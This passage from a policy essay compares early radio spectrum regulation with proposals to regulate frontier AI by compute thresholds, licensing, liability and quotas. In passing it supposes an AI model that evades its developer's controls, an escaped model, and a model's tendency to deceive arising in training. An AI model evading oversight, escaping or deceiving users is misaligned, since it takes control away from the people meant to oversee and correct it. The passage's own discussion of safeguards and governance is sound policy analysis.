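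Coase also expected owners to sell frequencies to one another, but Webb and colleagues find that little trading has taken place in the two decades since governments began to allow it. A company may not want to sell to a rival, and it has less reason to buy from one while the government keeps offering new bands. Most rules also stop a buyer from changing how a frequency is used, which prevents the most valuable trades. Webb and colleagues describe one British exception, a licence that limited the interference a company caused but left it free to choose its equipment. The American firm Qualcomm bought the frequencies for mobile television and later sold them to Vodafone, which used them for 4G phones.

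### Shared and unlicensed bands

Advocates of open sharing accept that frequencies are limited but question whether each one needs an owner. Anyone can use a Wi-Fi router without a licence. The router checks for other signals, waits if it detects one, then sends a short burst at low power. Walls and distance weaken the burst, so a household at the other end of the street can use the same channel. Exclusive rights would suit Wi-Fi poorly because millions of people would have to bargain over signals that last a few thousandths of a second.

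Manufacturers of equipment for these bands must still keep within power limits and usually need approval for their designs, so regulation has moved from the user to the product. The 1912 Act relied on human operators to follow similar habits of using the least power necessary and taking turns.

Sharing has a weakness that licences avoid, because a user who is promised no protection has no remedy when too many others arrive. In *Red Lion* the Court described the citizens' band as increasingly congested, and quoted a 1965 ruling that "if everybody could say anything, many could say nothing". Wi-Fi copes better because its signals are brief and do not travel far. A mobile company planning to spend billions of dollars on masts would be unlikely to accept the risk of such congestion.

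Some newer systems give different users different degrees of protection. In the American Citizens Broadband Radio Service, a band around 3.5 GHz, Navy radars have priority, followed by companies that bought licences, and anyone else can use what is left. Equipment uses a database to find free channels, and users are moved when a radar needs theirs. This resembles the quarter-hours reserved for the Navy in 1912, except that the Navy now takes the channel only when it has something to transmit.

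Regulators now mix these approaches and argue mostly about the proportions. Blackman (2026) reports in *Spectrum supercycle* that the United States plans further auctions in 2027 and 2028, while the British regulator is trying to balance mobile networks and Wi-Fi in the upper part of the 6 GHz band. Westling and Stout also want a mixture, and would judge it by its total economic value instead of auction revenue alone. That seems right, since a government that counted only revenue would sell every band and leave none for Wi-Fi.

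### Whether scarcity still justifies control of broadcasting

*Red Lion* remains the law, but few people still defend its reasoning. The FCC said in 1987 that scarcity no longer justified weaker protection for broadcasters' speech. Justice Clarence Thomas has criticised the ruling, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Thomas Expresses Disagreement with Red Lion and Pacifica*. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Red Lion Should Be Overturned by Legal Challenge or Congressional Action* notes that the Supreme Court has refused to extend the ruling to cable television or the internet. Even so, the FCC began a May 2026 notice about broadcasters' duties by restating the scarcity argument.

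*Comments to FCC Regarding Statutory Equal Opportunities Requirements* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, makes the fullest recent attack on the scarcity argument. It argues that auctions, lotteries and unlicensed bands have all prevented interference without anyone judging what people say. One candidate's speech causes no more interference than another's, so, on this argument, a rule about candidates cannot be justified as a way to prevent interference.

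This is convincing, but ITIF goes too far when it says that spectrum is no scarcer than any other medium. A second station on the same channel can make the first impossible to hear, whereas a newspaper that buys more paper does not make its rival unreadable. That difference justifies limiting where, when and how strongly people transmit, and turning someone away if a channel is full. It does not justify deciding whom to turn away by the content of their programmes, because a price or a lottery could settle that instead.

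In *The Government Shouldn't License Speech*, Jamison (2026) proposes auctioning broadcasting frequencies like any others, because officials who can renew a licence can also threaten not to. A case decided on 25 November 2026 supports this concern. The FCC had begun an early review of the licences of ABC's local stations, which it said concerned possible racial discrimination in the company's diversity practices. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) reports that Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the review as retaliation for the network's journalism and satire. The FCC had not refused to renew any licence, but the judge found that the risk of losing one was enough to discourage a broadcaster from speaking. ABC's lawyers said the pressure had already led the network to put a late-night interview with a Senate candidate on YouTube instead of broadcasting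 it.

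## How computing power differs from spectrum

Unlike the radio spectrum, computing power is manufactured. AI developers can buy more chips, and better training methods let them get more from the chips they already have. A fixed compute threshold therefore goes out of date much faster than a wavelength limit like the 200 metres in the 1912 Act. Compute still runs short, though, and in late 2026 the leading developers could not get as many chips as they wanted.

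### Chips, transmitters and frequencies

A chip is more like a radio transmitter than a frequency. In 1912 companies could build as many transmitters as they could sell, but nobody could create more spectrum for them to use. People who contrast finite spectrum with limitless compute are comparing the medium that radio users shared with the equipment that AI developers buy. Two developers who train models at the same time do not share a medium like this, although they may compete for the same chips and electricity.

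Chips are also private property. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. An American broadcasting licence has given its holder no ownership of the frequency since 1927, so the government can impose conditions in return for the use of a public resource. For chips that a company has bought, the government has to justify conditions instead by the harm the owner might do with them, as Congress did in 1912 when it regulated privately owned transmitters.

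Chips soon become outdated, whereas a frequency does not wear out. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A developer therefore has to keep buying new chips to stay at the frontier. The two resources are alike in that unused time on either cannot be saved for later.

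Computing power is limited in the short term, as spectrum is, but its supply can grow over a few years. A developer who rents a chip for an hour keeps everyone else from using it during that time, just as one broadcaster can fill a channel. Over a few years, manufacturers make more chips if developers bid more for them, so one developer's share need not come out of another's, whereas higher bids from broadcasters cannot add frequencies below 1,500 kHz.

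While production is catching up, the largest buyers leave less computing power for everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If a company with a tenth of the world's computing power kept growing fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold a year, it would own all of it in about five years. Growth this fast has to slow unless manufacturers increase production faster.

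### Growth in chips and training runs

Manufacturers are already expanding production very quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

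Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, puts the world's stock of AI computing power at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. The stock had tripled in a year, so about 10 million of these were new. If additions in 2026 are 2.5 times as large, the stock will reach about 40 million by the end of the year. Sales in the third quarter fit that pace. Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips, with the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice what it had shipped in the previous quarter.

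Single sites are growing even faster. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. One recent record-holder, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. If each sustained the 4 × 10^14 operations a second assumed earlier, the site would reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations in about four days.

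Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six times. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which is five times the American threshold and fifty times the European one. These figures are mostly outsiders' estimates because developers seldom publish their own, and Anthropic said in December 2026 that outsiders had usually guessed too high for its models.

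As training compute grows, a fixed threshold tends to cover too many developers. Ansari notes that training compute for frontier systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, and that researchers have recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26 operations. The European law allows its threshold to change but contains no formula for changing it. To keep covering only the largest few projects, legislators would have to raise the threshold every year or two.

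### Algorithmic efficiency

As developers find better model designs, training text and methods for adjusting a model's parameters, they need less compute to reach a given capability. This improvement in algorithmic efficiency is a reason to lower the compute threshold.

One example is a design called "mixture of experts." The model described earlier uses all 400 billion of its adjustable values on every word fragment, so training it takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. A mixture-of-experts model of the same size might use only the 40 billion values most relevant to each fragment. Training it would take about a tenth as many operations, or 3.6 × 10^24. It would probably be somewhat less capable, so the reduction in operations for the same capability would be less than tenfold.

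Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put the combined effect of such improvements at about sixfold a year. If a capability needs C₀ operations today, then after t years it needs

C = C₀ / 6^t

A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 15 months and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. By contrast, although engineers learned to do far more with short waves, a station that obeyed the 200-metre limit in 1912 would still obey it now.

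The exact rate is uncertain, but even if methods improved only threefold a year, the fall from 10^26 to 10^25 would take about 25 months, less time than many legislatures take to amend a law.

A more serious complication is that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which mixture of experts saves a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations but a factor of 4 at 10^25. If real improvements follow this pattern, a hobbyist benefits much less than a company working just below the threshold. Regulators could then worry somewhat less about hobbyists, but they should watch companies just below the threshold.

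Cheaper chips add to the effect. At $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. Epoch AI finds that the amount of computing a dollar buys has doubled about every two and a half years. If that continues and better methods cut the computing needed to a sixth each year, the same capability will cost about $2 million in two years, which a small company could afford.

Officials would also find it harder to detect AI training. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in under ten months, at a site too small for satellites to identify reliably.

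Legislators could avoid a fixed number by defining the frontier relative to the best models of the day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. This definition would not need revising as the technology improves. But it would exclude a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon once that model fell more than a year behind, even though the model would be no safer. A developer also cannot be sure before training whether its model will qualify. A relative definition suits audits of the leading companies better than it suits a rule about dangerous capabilities.

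### Frontier models trained with less than 10^26 operations

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress. He also maintains that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

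The first of these statements is a problem for the American threshold. California, New York and Illinois require a report on a new model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations, so most of the year's Claude models would not need one. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer if one of its models had passed the threshold. But these laws would not cover a newer company that learned the same methods and never trained a larger model.

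The disclosure covers most of the models, but not all. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous backslashN (2026) says that Anthropic's count includes the later stages of training, and worries that the finding undermines international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations. If so, the threshold still covers the models that most need attention, for now. But if the computation needed to match a given model falls sixfold a year, then after about eight months a developer could match a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations using fewer than 10^26.

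Kaplan's two statements are compatible because the final training run is only a small part of what a developer does with its chips. Researchers try out ideas in many smaller runs, most of which never become products, and this work produces the methods that make the final run cheap. Epoch AI estimates that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The $140 million estimated above for a run of 10^26 operations would be about 1.4 per cent of that, or less than 3 per cent if chips cost twice as much.

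A law could therefore measure the total compute a company controls as well as the size of its largest run. The total is harder to reduce through more efficient methods, since a company that saves compute will usually use it for more research. But the total would also include chips used to serve customers, so a company that only ran other developers' models might look like a leading developer. Officials would need to know how each company divides its compute among research, training and serving customers.

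Anthropic began publishing how it allocates its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and it plans to let outside evaluators check its measurements. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that every leading company make similar disclosures regularly and that an independent auditor verify them. Under current law, developers can choose whether to publish this information.

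### Reinforcement learning

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word fragment in an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

The result of pretraining is fairly easy to measure. If a model gives the correct next fragment of text a probability p, its loss on that fragment is −ln p, and the pretraining loss is the average over a large body of text. A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of one-half would have a loss of about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures and proposed that developers adopt common limits based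 on loss and other measurements. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at the evaluation group METR who considered this "directionally much better than just compute", because much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from efficiency.

Kaplan replied that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. As evidence, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the OpenAI models GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of capability. GPT-4.5 has a better loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on loss alone could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

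Anthropic tested the models with different settings, so the scores are not perfectly comparable, but a gap of 22 points between models with the same loss is hard to dismiss. Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage developers to use more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Each company measures loss on its own data, so a legal limit would need a common test.

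A compute threshold has a similar weakness even if it counts reinforcement learning, as the three state laws do. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-value model gives it 10 million problems and 100 attempts at each, with 10,000 word fragments per attempt, for a total of 10^13 fragments. By the same rule of thumb, generating them and adjusting the model would take about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, bringing the total to 6 × 10^25. The model might then be far more capable, but it would still be below the American threshold. The laws count operations in both stages equally, although one stage may add much more capability per operation than the other.

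A developer can also use an older model to write training material for a new one. California's rule for adding up training compute does not mention the compute the older model uses to do this. Two developers could report very different totals for similar models because one had moved much of its computing into preparing the data.

### Compute used to run a model

After training, a developer can get more out of a model by spending more compute each time somebody uses it, which engineers call inference. The model can reason at greater length before answering or try a problem many times. If it succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

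1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time will succeed at least once in fifty independent attempts about 92 per cent of the time. Attempts often fail for the same reason, so the actual figure is usually lower. The user also needs a way to recognise the successful attempt. This is easy for a hacker who can test whether an attack works, and much harder for someone who wants a reliable medical opinion.

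A threshold on training does not count capability gained after training. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations when a model answers once might need only 10^24 if the model could make repeated attempts or reason longer. These figures are illustrative, but extra computation during use can reduce the training needed. Ansari adds that developers can connect a modest model to tools and a lasting memory, which may make it a capable agent without further training. Every threshold in Ansari's survey, including the European Union's, applies only to training.

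Applying the same kind of threshold to inference would not help much. Running a model takes about two operations per adjustable value for each word fragment, a third of what training takes per fragment. If each attempt is 10,000 fragments long, fifty attempts by the 400-billion-value model use about 4 × 10^17 operations, roughly a hundred-millionth of its original training. An official cannot identify a dangerous request by its size, because a student checking a long essay may use just as many operations. The company's total inference is large enough to measure, but most of it is ordinary business.

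Counting operations also understates how quickly capacity to run models is growing. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Running an agent depends heavily on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data, both of which have also improved in newer chips.

Ansari would still keep training thresholds as a first screen, which seems right. A model must be trained before anyone can run it, and large training runs remain much easier to count than uses. But a regulator should test a model with the tools and amount of inference that a determined user could afford, because a test that allows only one quick answer may miss the capability that worries the regulator.

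### Chips, memory and power in 2026

Developers cannot order as much compute as they like, even if the supply is growing quickly. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that leaders at most of the major AI companies had publicly said they wanted more chips than they could get. Production depends on several inputs, and a shortage of any one holds up the rest.

| Input | Main suppliers | State of supply |
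|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | All three effectively sold out |
| Packaging that joins the memory to the processor | TSMC | Four chip designers used over 90% of capacity in 2025 |
| Advanced processor wafers | TSMC | Less tight in 2024 and 2025; short by March 2026 |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | One supplier in the world |
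| Electricity | Local power companies | AI data centres can draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York state |

Memory has been the AI chip component in shortest supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* forecasts that the bottleneck will last through 2027, and reports that customers have offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and even for the ASML machines to equip them. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 per cent of this memory, by value, in 2025. The shortage also raised memory prices for makers of phones, cars and games consoles, because they buy from the same suppliers.

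Rental prices for older chips are some of the best evidence of a real shortage. Chips normally become cheaper to rent as newer ones arrive. But in March, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reported that rental prices were still rising for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, although they were almost two generations old. Developers would be unlikely to pay more for old chips if they could easily get new ones.

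Governments have added to the shortage in some countries. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Smugglers have evaded the restrictions, however, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total.

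Governments can control AI chips in a way they never could control transmitters, because so few companies supply the chips. A boy in 1912 could build a spark transmitter from parts that no official could have tracked, but nobody can build an H100 at home. This control will weaken if more countries learn to make advanced chips. Huawei already makes its own through a separate supply chain and accounted for about 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025. China is still far behind, however. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest American site.

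### Two kinds of scarcity

Compute is also bounded in the long run, because every chip needs electricity. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computing per watt as its A100 of 2020, an improvement of roughly a third each year. If the stock of compute kept growing by a factor of 2.5 each year and efficiency kept improving at that rate, power use would grow by a factor of about 1.9 each year. Starting from 20 gigawatts, it would reach almost 500 gigawatts in five years, close to the average electricity use of the United States. Growth will probably slow before then, as developers run out of power stations or money.

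Compute is scarce in the way most manufactured goods are when demand exceeds what factories can produce. High prices lead suppliers to build more, and the memory chip shortage should ease as new production lines open, though another input may then run short. Spectrum is scarce because signals interfere with each other. Better equipment can fit more signals in, but paying more for a frequency does not create another like it.

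The shortage of compute also gives the public little lasting protection from dangerous models. It limits how many chips a developer can buy this year, but as methods improve, developers need fewer chips to reach a given capability. In 1943 the Supreme Court justified choosing among broadcasters on the ground that there were not enough frequencies for everyone who wanted one. Chip sellers already ration compute by price, so a licensing law for AI would need a different justification.

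## Interference between users and harm to outsiders

The usual justification for licensing AI developers is the harm a model could do to people who neither built it nor chose to use it. But Congress wrote the Radio Act of 1912 mainly to stop radio users from harming one another. It gave three purposes for the Act's operating rules: to reduce interference between stations, make communication easier, and get distress signals through promptly. Only the distress rules mainly benefited people who did not use radio.

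### How the harms differ

Interference was unusually easy to regulate. Stations usually interfered with each other, so each gained when the others obeyed the rules, and the interference ended when the offender stopped transmitting.

| Feature | Interference between stations | Severe harm from an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | Mostly other radio users | Mostly people outside the industry |
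| When it appears | At once | Perhaps months after release |
| How often it happens | Daily | Perhaps only once |
| How officials find the cause | They follow the signal | They may not know which model helped, or whether any did |
| How it ends | The transmitter stops | Switching off the model may not undo the damage |
| Who gains when a licensee complies | Other licensees | Mostly outsiders |

The contrast has exceptions on both sides. A powerful station could drown out a weak one while receiving little interference in return, and some harm from AI, such as the harm from a chatbot's bad advice, appears quickly and falls on a customer who can complain. But frontier AI laws are mainly about rarer events, such as an epidemic that somebody starts with a model's help.

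### Bargains, complaints, fines and lawsuits

Two broadcasters on one wavelength could agree to divide the evening, and Coase thought clear rights would make such bargains common. The people at risk from an AI model cannot bargain like this. Nobody knows beforehand who would die in an epidemic, and anyone who paid a developer to be careful would also protect everyone else, so most people would wait for others to pay. A developer's customers can bargain, but a bank will ask for a model that protects its accounts and has little reason to care whether the model would help a stranger make a poison.

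Complaints also fail to warn regulators about a model's dangerous ability, because outsiders cannot notice it until somebody uses it. By contrast, a radio listener in 1924 who could not hear a concert knew that something was wrong, even when the letter to the inspector blamed the wrong neighbour. A developer's own staff may know about a dangerous ability earlier, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) suggests protecting employees who report safety problems to the government.

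Radio users also policed themselves fairly well until Zenith stopped cooperating. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can produce something similar in AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them, which he says makes those companies more interested in the practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but he admits that commercial pressure also drives a race to the bottom, and he wants legislation as well. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all and points out that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow.

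Recruits can reward only the practices they hear about, so this mechanism does little to encourage an expensive precaution that nobody outside the company can see. Developers share an interest in rules that bind them all, because a company that holds back a model alone may lose customers to its rivals. That may be one reason OpenAI asked Congress to require testing before release, a request Stanciuc (2026) describes in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

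Lawsuits give a developer a reason to protect outsiders, but only up to a point. Suppose a safeguard costs c and lowers by p the probability of a disaster that would do damage H. The safeguard is worth buying if c is less than pH. A developer that cares only about being sued will buy it only if

c < p × q × min(H, A)

where A is the most the company can pay, and q is the chance that the victims can trace the damage to it and win.

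A safeguard that costs $20 million and removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 billion in damage would prevent $100 million of harm on average. A company that could pay only $5 billion would expect to save at most $5 million in damages, so it would skip the safeguard. A company that could pay the full $100 billion would buy it if victims were certain to win their lawsuits. If victims had a one-in-ten chance of winning, the expected saving would fall to $10 million, and this company would skip it too.

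Compulsory insurance would raise the amount available to pay damages (A), but only up to what insurers could pay. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) says that legal immunities block some claims and that companies can structure their businesses so that plaintiffs who win can collect little.

A fine for breaking a safety rule has an advantage over a lawsuit because officials can impose it before a disaster. To work, the fine must still exceed the cost of the safeguard. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, a twentieth of the safeguard's cost in this example. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of up to $10 million a day could exceed that cost on the third day.

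### The distress rules of 1912

The Act did protect outsiders at sea, where passengers who did not use radio themselves might depend on it in an emergency. Where practicable, a ship had to be able to send a distress call, SOS, that a similarly equipped ship could receive 100 nautical miles away by day. Any station that heard the call had to stop sending until all messages about the emergency were over, unless it was helping.

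Other rules made it more likely that somebody would answer. Shore stations open to the public had to exchange messages with any ship, whatever make of equipment it carried, and to listen regularly on 300 metres for at least two minutes at a time. Congress drafted the listening rule carelessly, calling for intervals of "not less than fifteen minutes", which literally sets a minimum gap between checks and no maximum. The Navy also had to open any station to public messages, as far as government business allowed, if no commercial station within 100 nautical miles provided constant service.

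Congress set its heaviest penalty for false distress calls, with a maximum fine and prison term five times those for malicious interference. Any other false signal could bring a fine of $1,000 or two years in prison. The bans on false signals applied to people without licences and to foreign ships in American waters, and prosecutors did not have to show that anyone was harmed.

These rules are a better precedent for some AI duties than the division of wavelengths is. The 100-mile rule made ships prepare for an emergency and set a standard that an inspector could test. A comparable AI rule might require a developer to show in a drill that it can shut down a model on all its own computers within an hour. The duty to fall silent suggests that if one company reports that a training method has produced a model that evades its controls, other companies using the method should stop until they have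 checked their own models. The equivalent of the ban on false calls would be a heavy penalty for lying in a safety report, whether or not the lie led to harm.

The distress rules, however, are not a precedent for approving AI models in advance, because the danger to passengers came from icebergs and reefs, and radio helped rescue them. Early radio law came closest to advance approval when it required inspections of passenger steamers, but inspectors could not stop a ship from sailing. Supporters of AI licensing therefore mostly cite the regulation of aircraft, medicines and nuclear power.

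### The case for approval before harm

*Frontier AI Regulation* is an early and detailed argument for licences. Its contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though the paper says not all of them endorsed every claim. It gives three reasons for special rules. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and a developer may miss them. Once a model is in wide use, its developer struggles to prevent misuse. And models can spread quickly, through theft or open release, to people who remove the safeguards.

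Anderljung and colleagues point out that penalties come after harm has occurred, whereas a licence can prevent it. A developer would have to show that a model met set standards before releasing it widely, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. Because a model could cause harm before release if it were stolen or used internally, the government might also require a licence to develop it, with conditions on security and a risk assessment before training. Experimental aircraft already need a special certificate for test flights, and most American laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register and admit inspectors.

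Anderljung and colleagues wanted to license only the highest-risk work, and warned that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They also wanted the government to first develop standards and hire experts, since a regulator that knows less than the companies may end up serving their interests. Others were already less cautious. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving frontier models, quotes Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, telling the Senate that "we need a licensing regime".

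*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes regulating frontier training runs in stages. Companies would first notify the government of planned runs. As the risks grew, they might have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the run would be acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear plants do. Eventually a regulator might have to approve particular runs, as regulators now approve rocket launches. This order makes sense because officials would read many notices and safety cases before they could refuse approval.

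In 2026 the idea gained support from a leading developer. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous'* (2026) reports that Amodei called in June for mandatory outside audits and for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, as it grounds unsafe aircraft.

Some members of Congress want far more. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the Ban Superintelligence Act, under which a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI. The department's secretary would decide what counted as advanced and have complete access to developers' data centres. The worst offenders could go to prison for twenty years. Leaving the definition to the secretary would keep it up to date but invite the objection that Judge Wilkerson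 raised in the Zenith case.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objections

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known reply in 2023, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that malicious developers would not apply for licences, so governments would have to monitor data centres to catch them, and that this surveillance would have to become more intrusive as training became cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier of a given quality fell 44-fold. They also estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, had cost less than $1 million to train on 384 chips in sixty days.

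A supporter of licensing can answer that Falcon was far too small to need a licence. If each chip sustained 1.2 × 10^14 operations a second, the training run took about 2.4 × 10^23 operations, roughly a four-hundredth of the American threshold. But the trend has moved in the critics' favour. A 44-fold fall over seven years is about 1.7-fold a year, while the recent estimate for AI in general is sixfold a year. In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor thought licensing the most powerful models might gain a few years at most. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at no more than a few months.

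They would rather spend the effort on what they call resilience, making society better able to withstand attacks. Hospitals, schools and power grids could use AI to find their own security flaws, and companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully. These defences work no matter who built the attacker's model. Licensing could also weaken security by favouring established companies, because thousands of products that rely on one model share its flaws. And it burdens the companies that make tools instead of the people who misuse them.

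This is a strong argument against expecting licences to contain a dangerous ability permanently, but a weaker one against a short delay. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access may help for a while, and that testing before release can give defenders time to prepare. A few months could be enough to repair the most important software, if somebody pays for it. They also admit that American governments have been bad at funding resilience. But they argue that officials who rely on licensing will neglect other defences, so the damage will be greater when cheaper training makes the controls useless.

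*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), supports parts of both positions. It finds that controls can delay proliferation but can weaken even if policy stays the same, and that the long-term task is more to control whatever enables the models to cause harm than to control the models themselves.

Resilience offers less protection if the danger comes from the developer's own model. Better-defended hospitals would limit what an escaped model could do, but only the developer can look for the problem during training. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, counters that nobody can estimate such risks reliably, and that a government should not restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject. This argument weighs against refusing a licence based on a forecast, but it is much weaker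 when a test shows that a particular model helps beginners make a pathogen.

### Regulating uses or companies

Many critics of licensing would instead regulate what people do with AI. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, prefers by default to apply each industry's existing laws. This works well for a bank that uses AI to assess loans, because the bank knows its business and already has a regulator, but it works badly for large-scale crime. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, imagines AI agents committing 10,000 successful frauds in a day. The police would have to pursue each one, and the developer might have no duty to prevent more of them.

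Rules on uses are not always lighter either. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a Texas bill on AI in important decisions, such as hiring, might have required a business that advertised a job on social media to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They add that users can seldom detect a model's tendency to deceive, which would arise during training.

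Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the largest developers as companies, perhaps those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They compare these companies to banks, where a failure in procedures can suddenly make a sound financial product risky, whereas a medicine seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. AI developers keep changing their models and the systems around them, so approving a model once would not be enough. Company rules could also cover risks that a model licence would miss, such as the theft of a secret training method. A law that applied only to models with known dangerous abilities might discourage developers from looking for such abilities.

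These are good reasons to make the company responsible, but they leave open whether it should need permission before a release. Anderljung and colleagues would already require a developer to continue meeting the standards to keep its licence, and a law could impose the same condition on a company. A spending threshold, like the states' revenue test, would also fail to cover a small firm with a dangerous model.

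Ball suggests a voluntary alternative to a central regulator. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that met a higher standard of care, and those developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. This could improve safety if the bodies competed to find better methods. But outsiders harmed by that misuse would have certification in place of a claim for compensation, without having had a say in the arrangement.

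Anthropic has proposed something between a licence and a fine. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company told California's governor that the state should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk. The state could then act before anyone was hurt, without requiring developers to get permission for every release. But a court can act only on a danger that somebody has found, so the state would also need to require testing before release.

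## Rationing computing power by quota or permit

Congress could divide up the wavelengths in 1912 because they already existed, whereas a government that wanted to divide up computing power would first have to decide how much of it there should be. The United States came closest to doing this in January 2025, when it set quotas on the AI chips most countries could import. It abandoned the quotas before anybody had to comply. Other proposals would set ceilings on training by treaty or create a market in permits.

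### How a cap would make compute scarce

Suppose developers want to use 20 × 10^26 operations on large training runs next year, and chip makers can supply enough chips. Everyone can train, so permission to train has no price. If the government then limits the total to half that amount, permission becomes scarce even though chips are as plentiful as before. Some developers must give up runs they could have afforded, and they will pay for permission to avoid this.

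A ceiling on the computing power used in each training run leaves the total uncapped, because any number of developers can train models just below it. It resembles the 1912 Act's one-kilowatt limit on amateurs. A cap on total computing power is more like a band of wavelengths, where one user's share leaves less for the rest.

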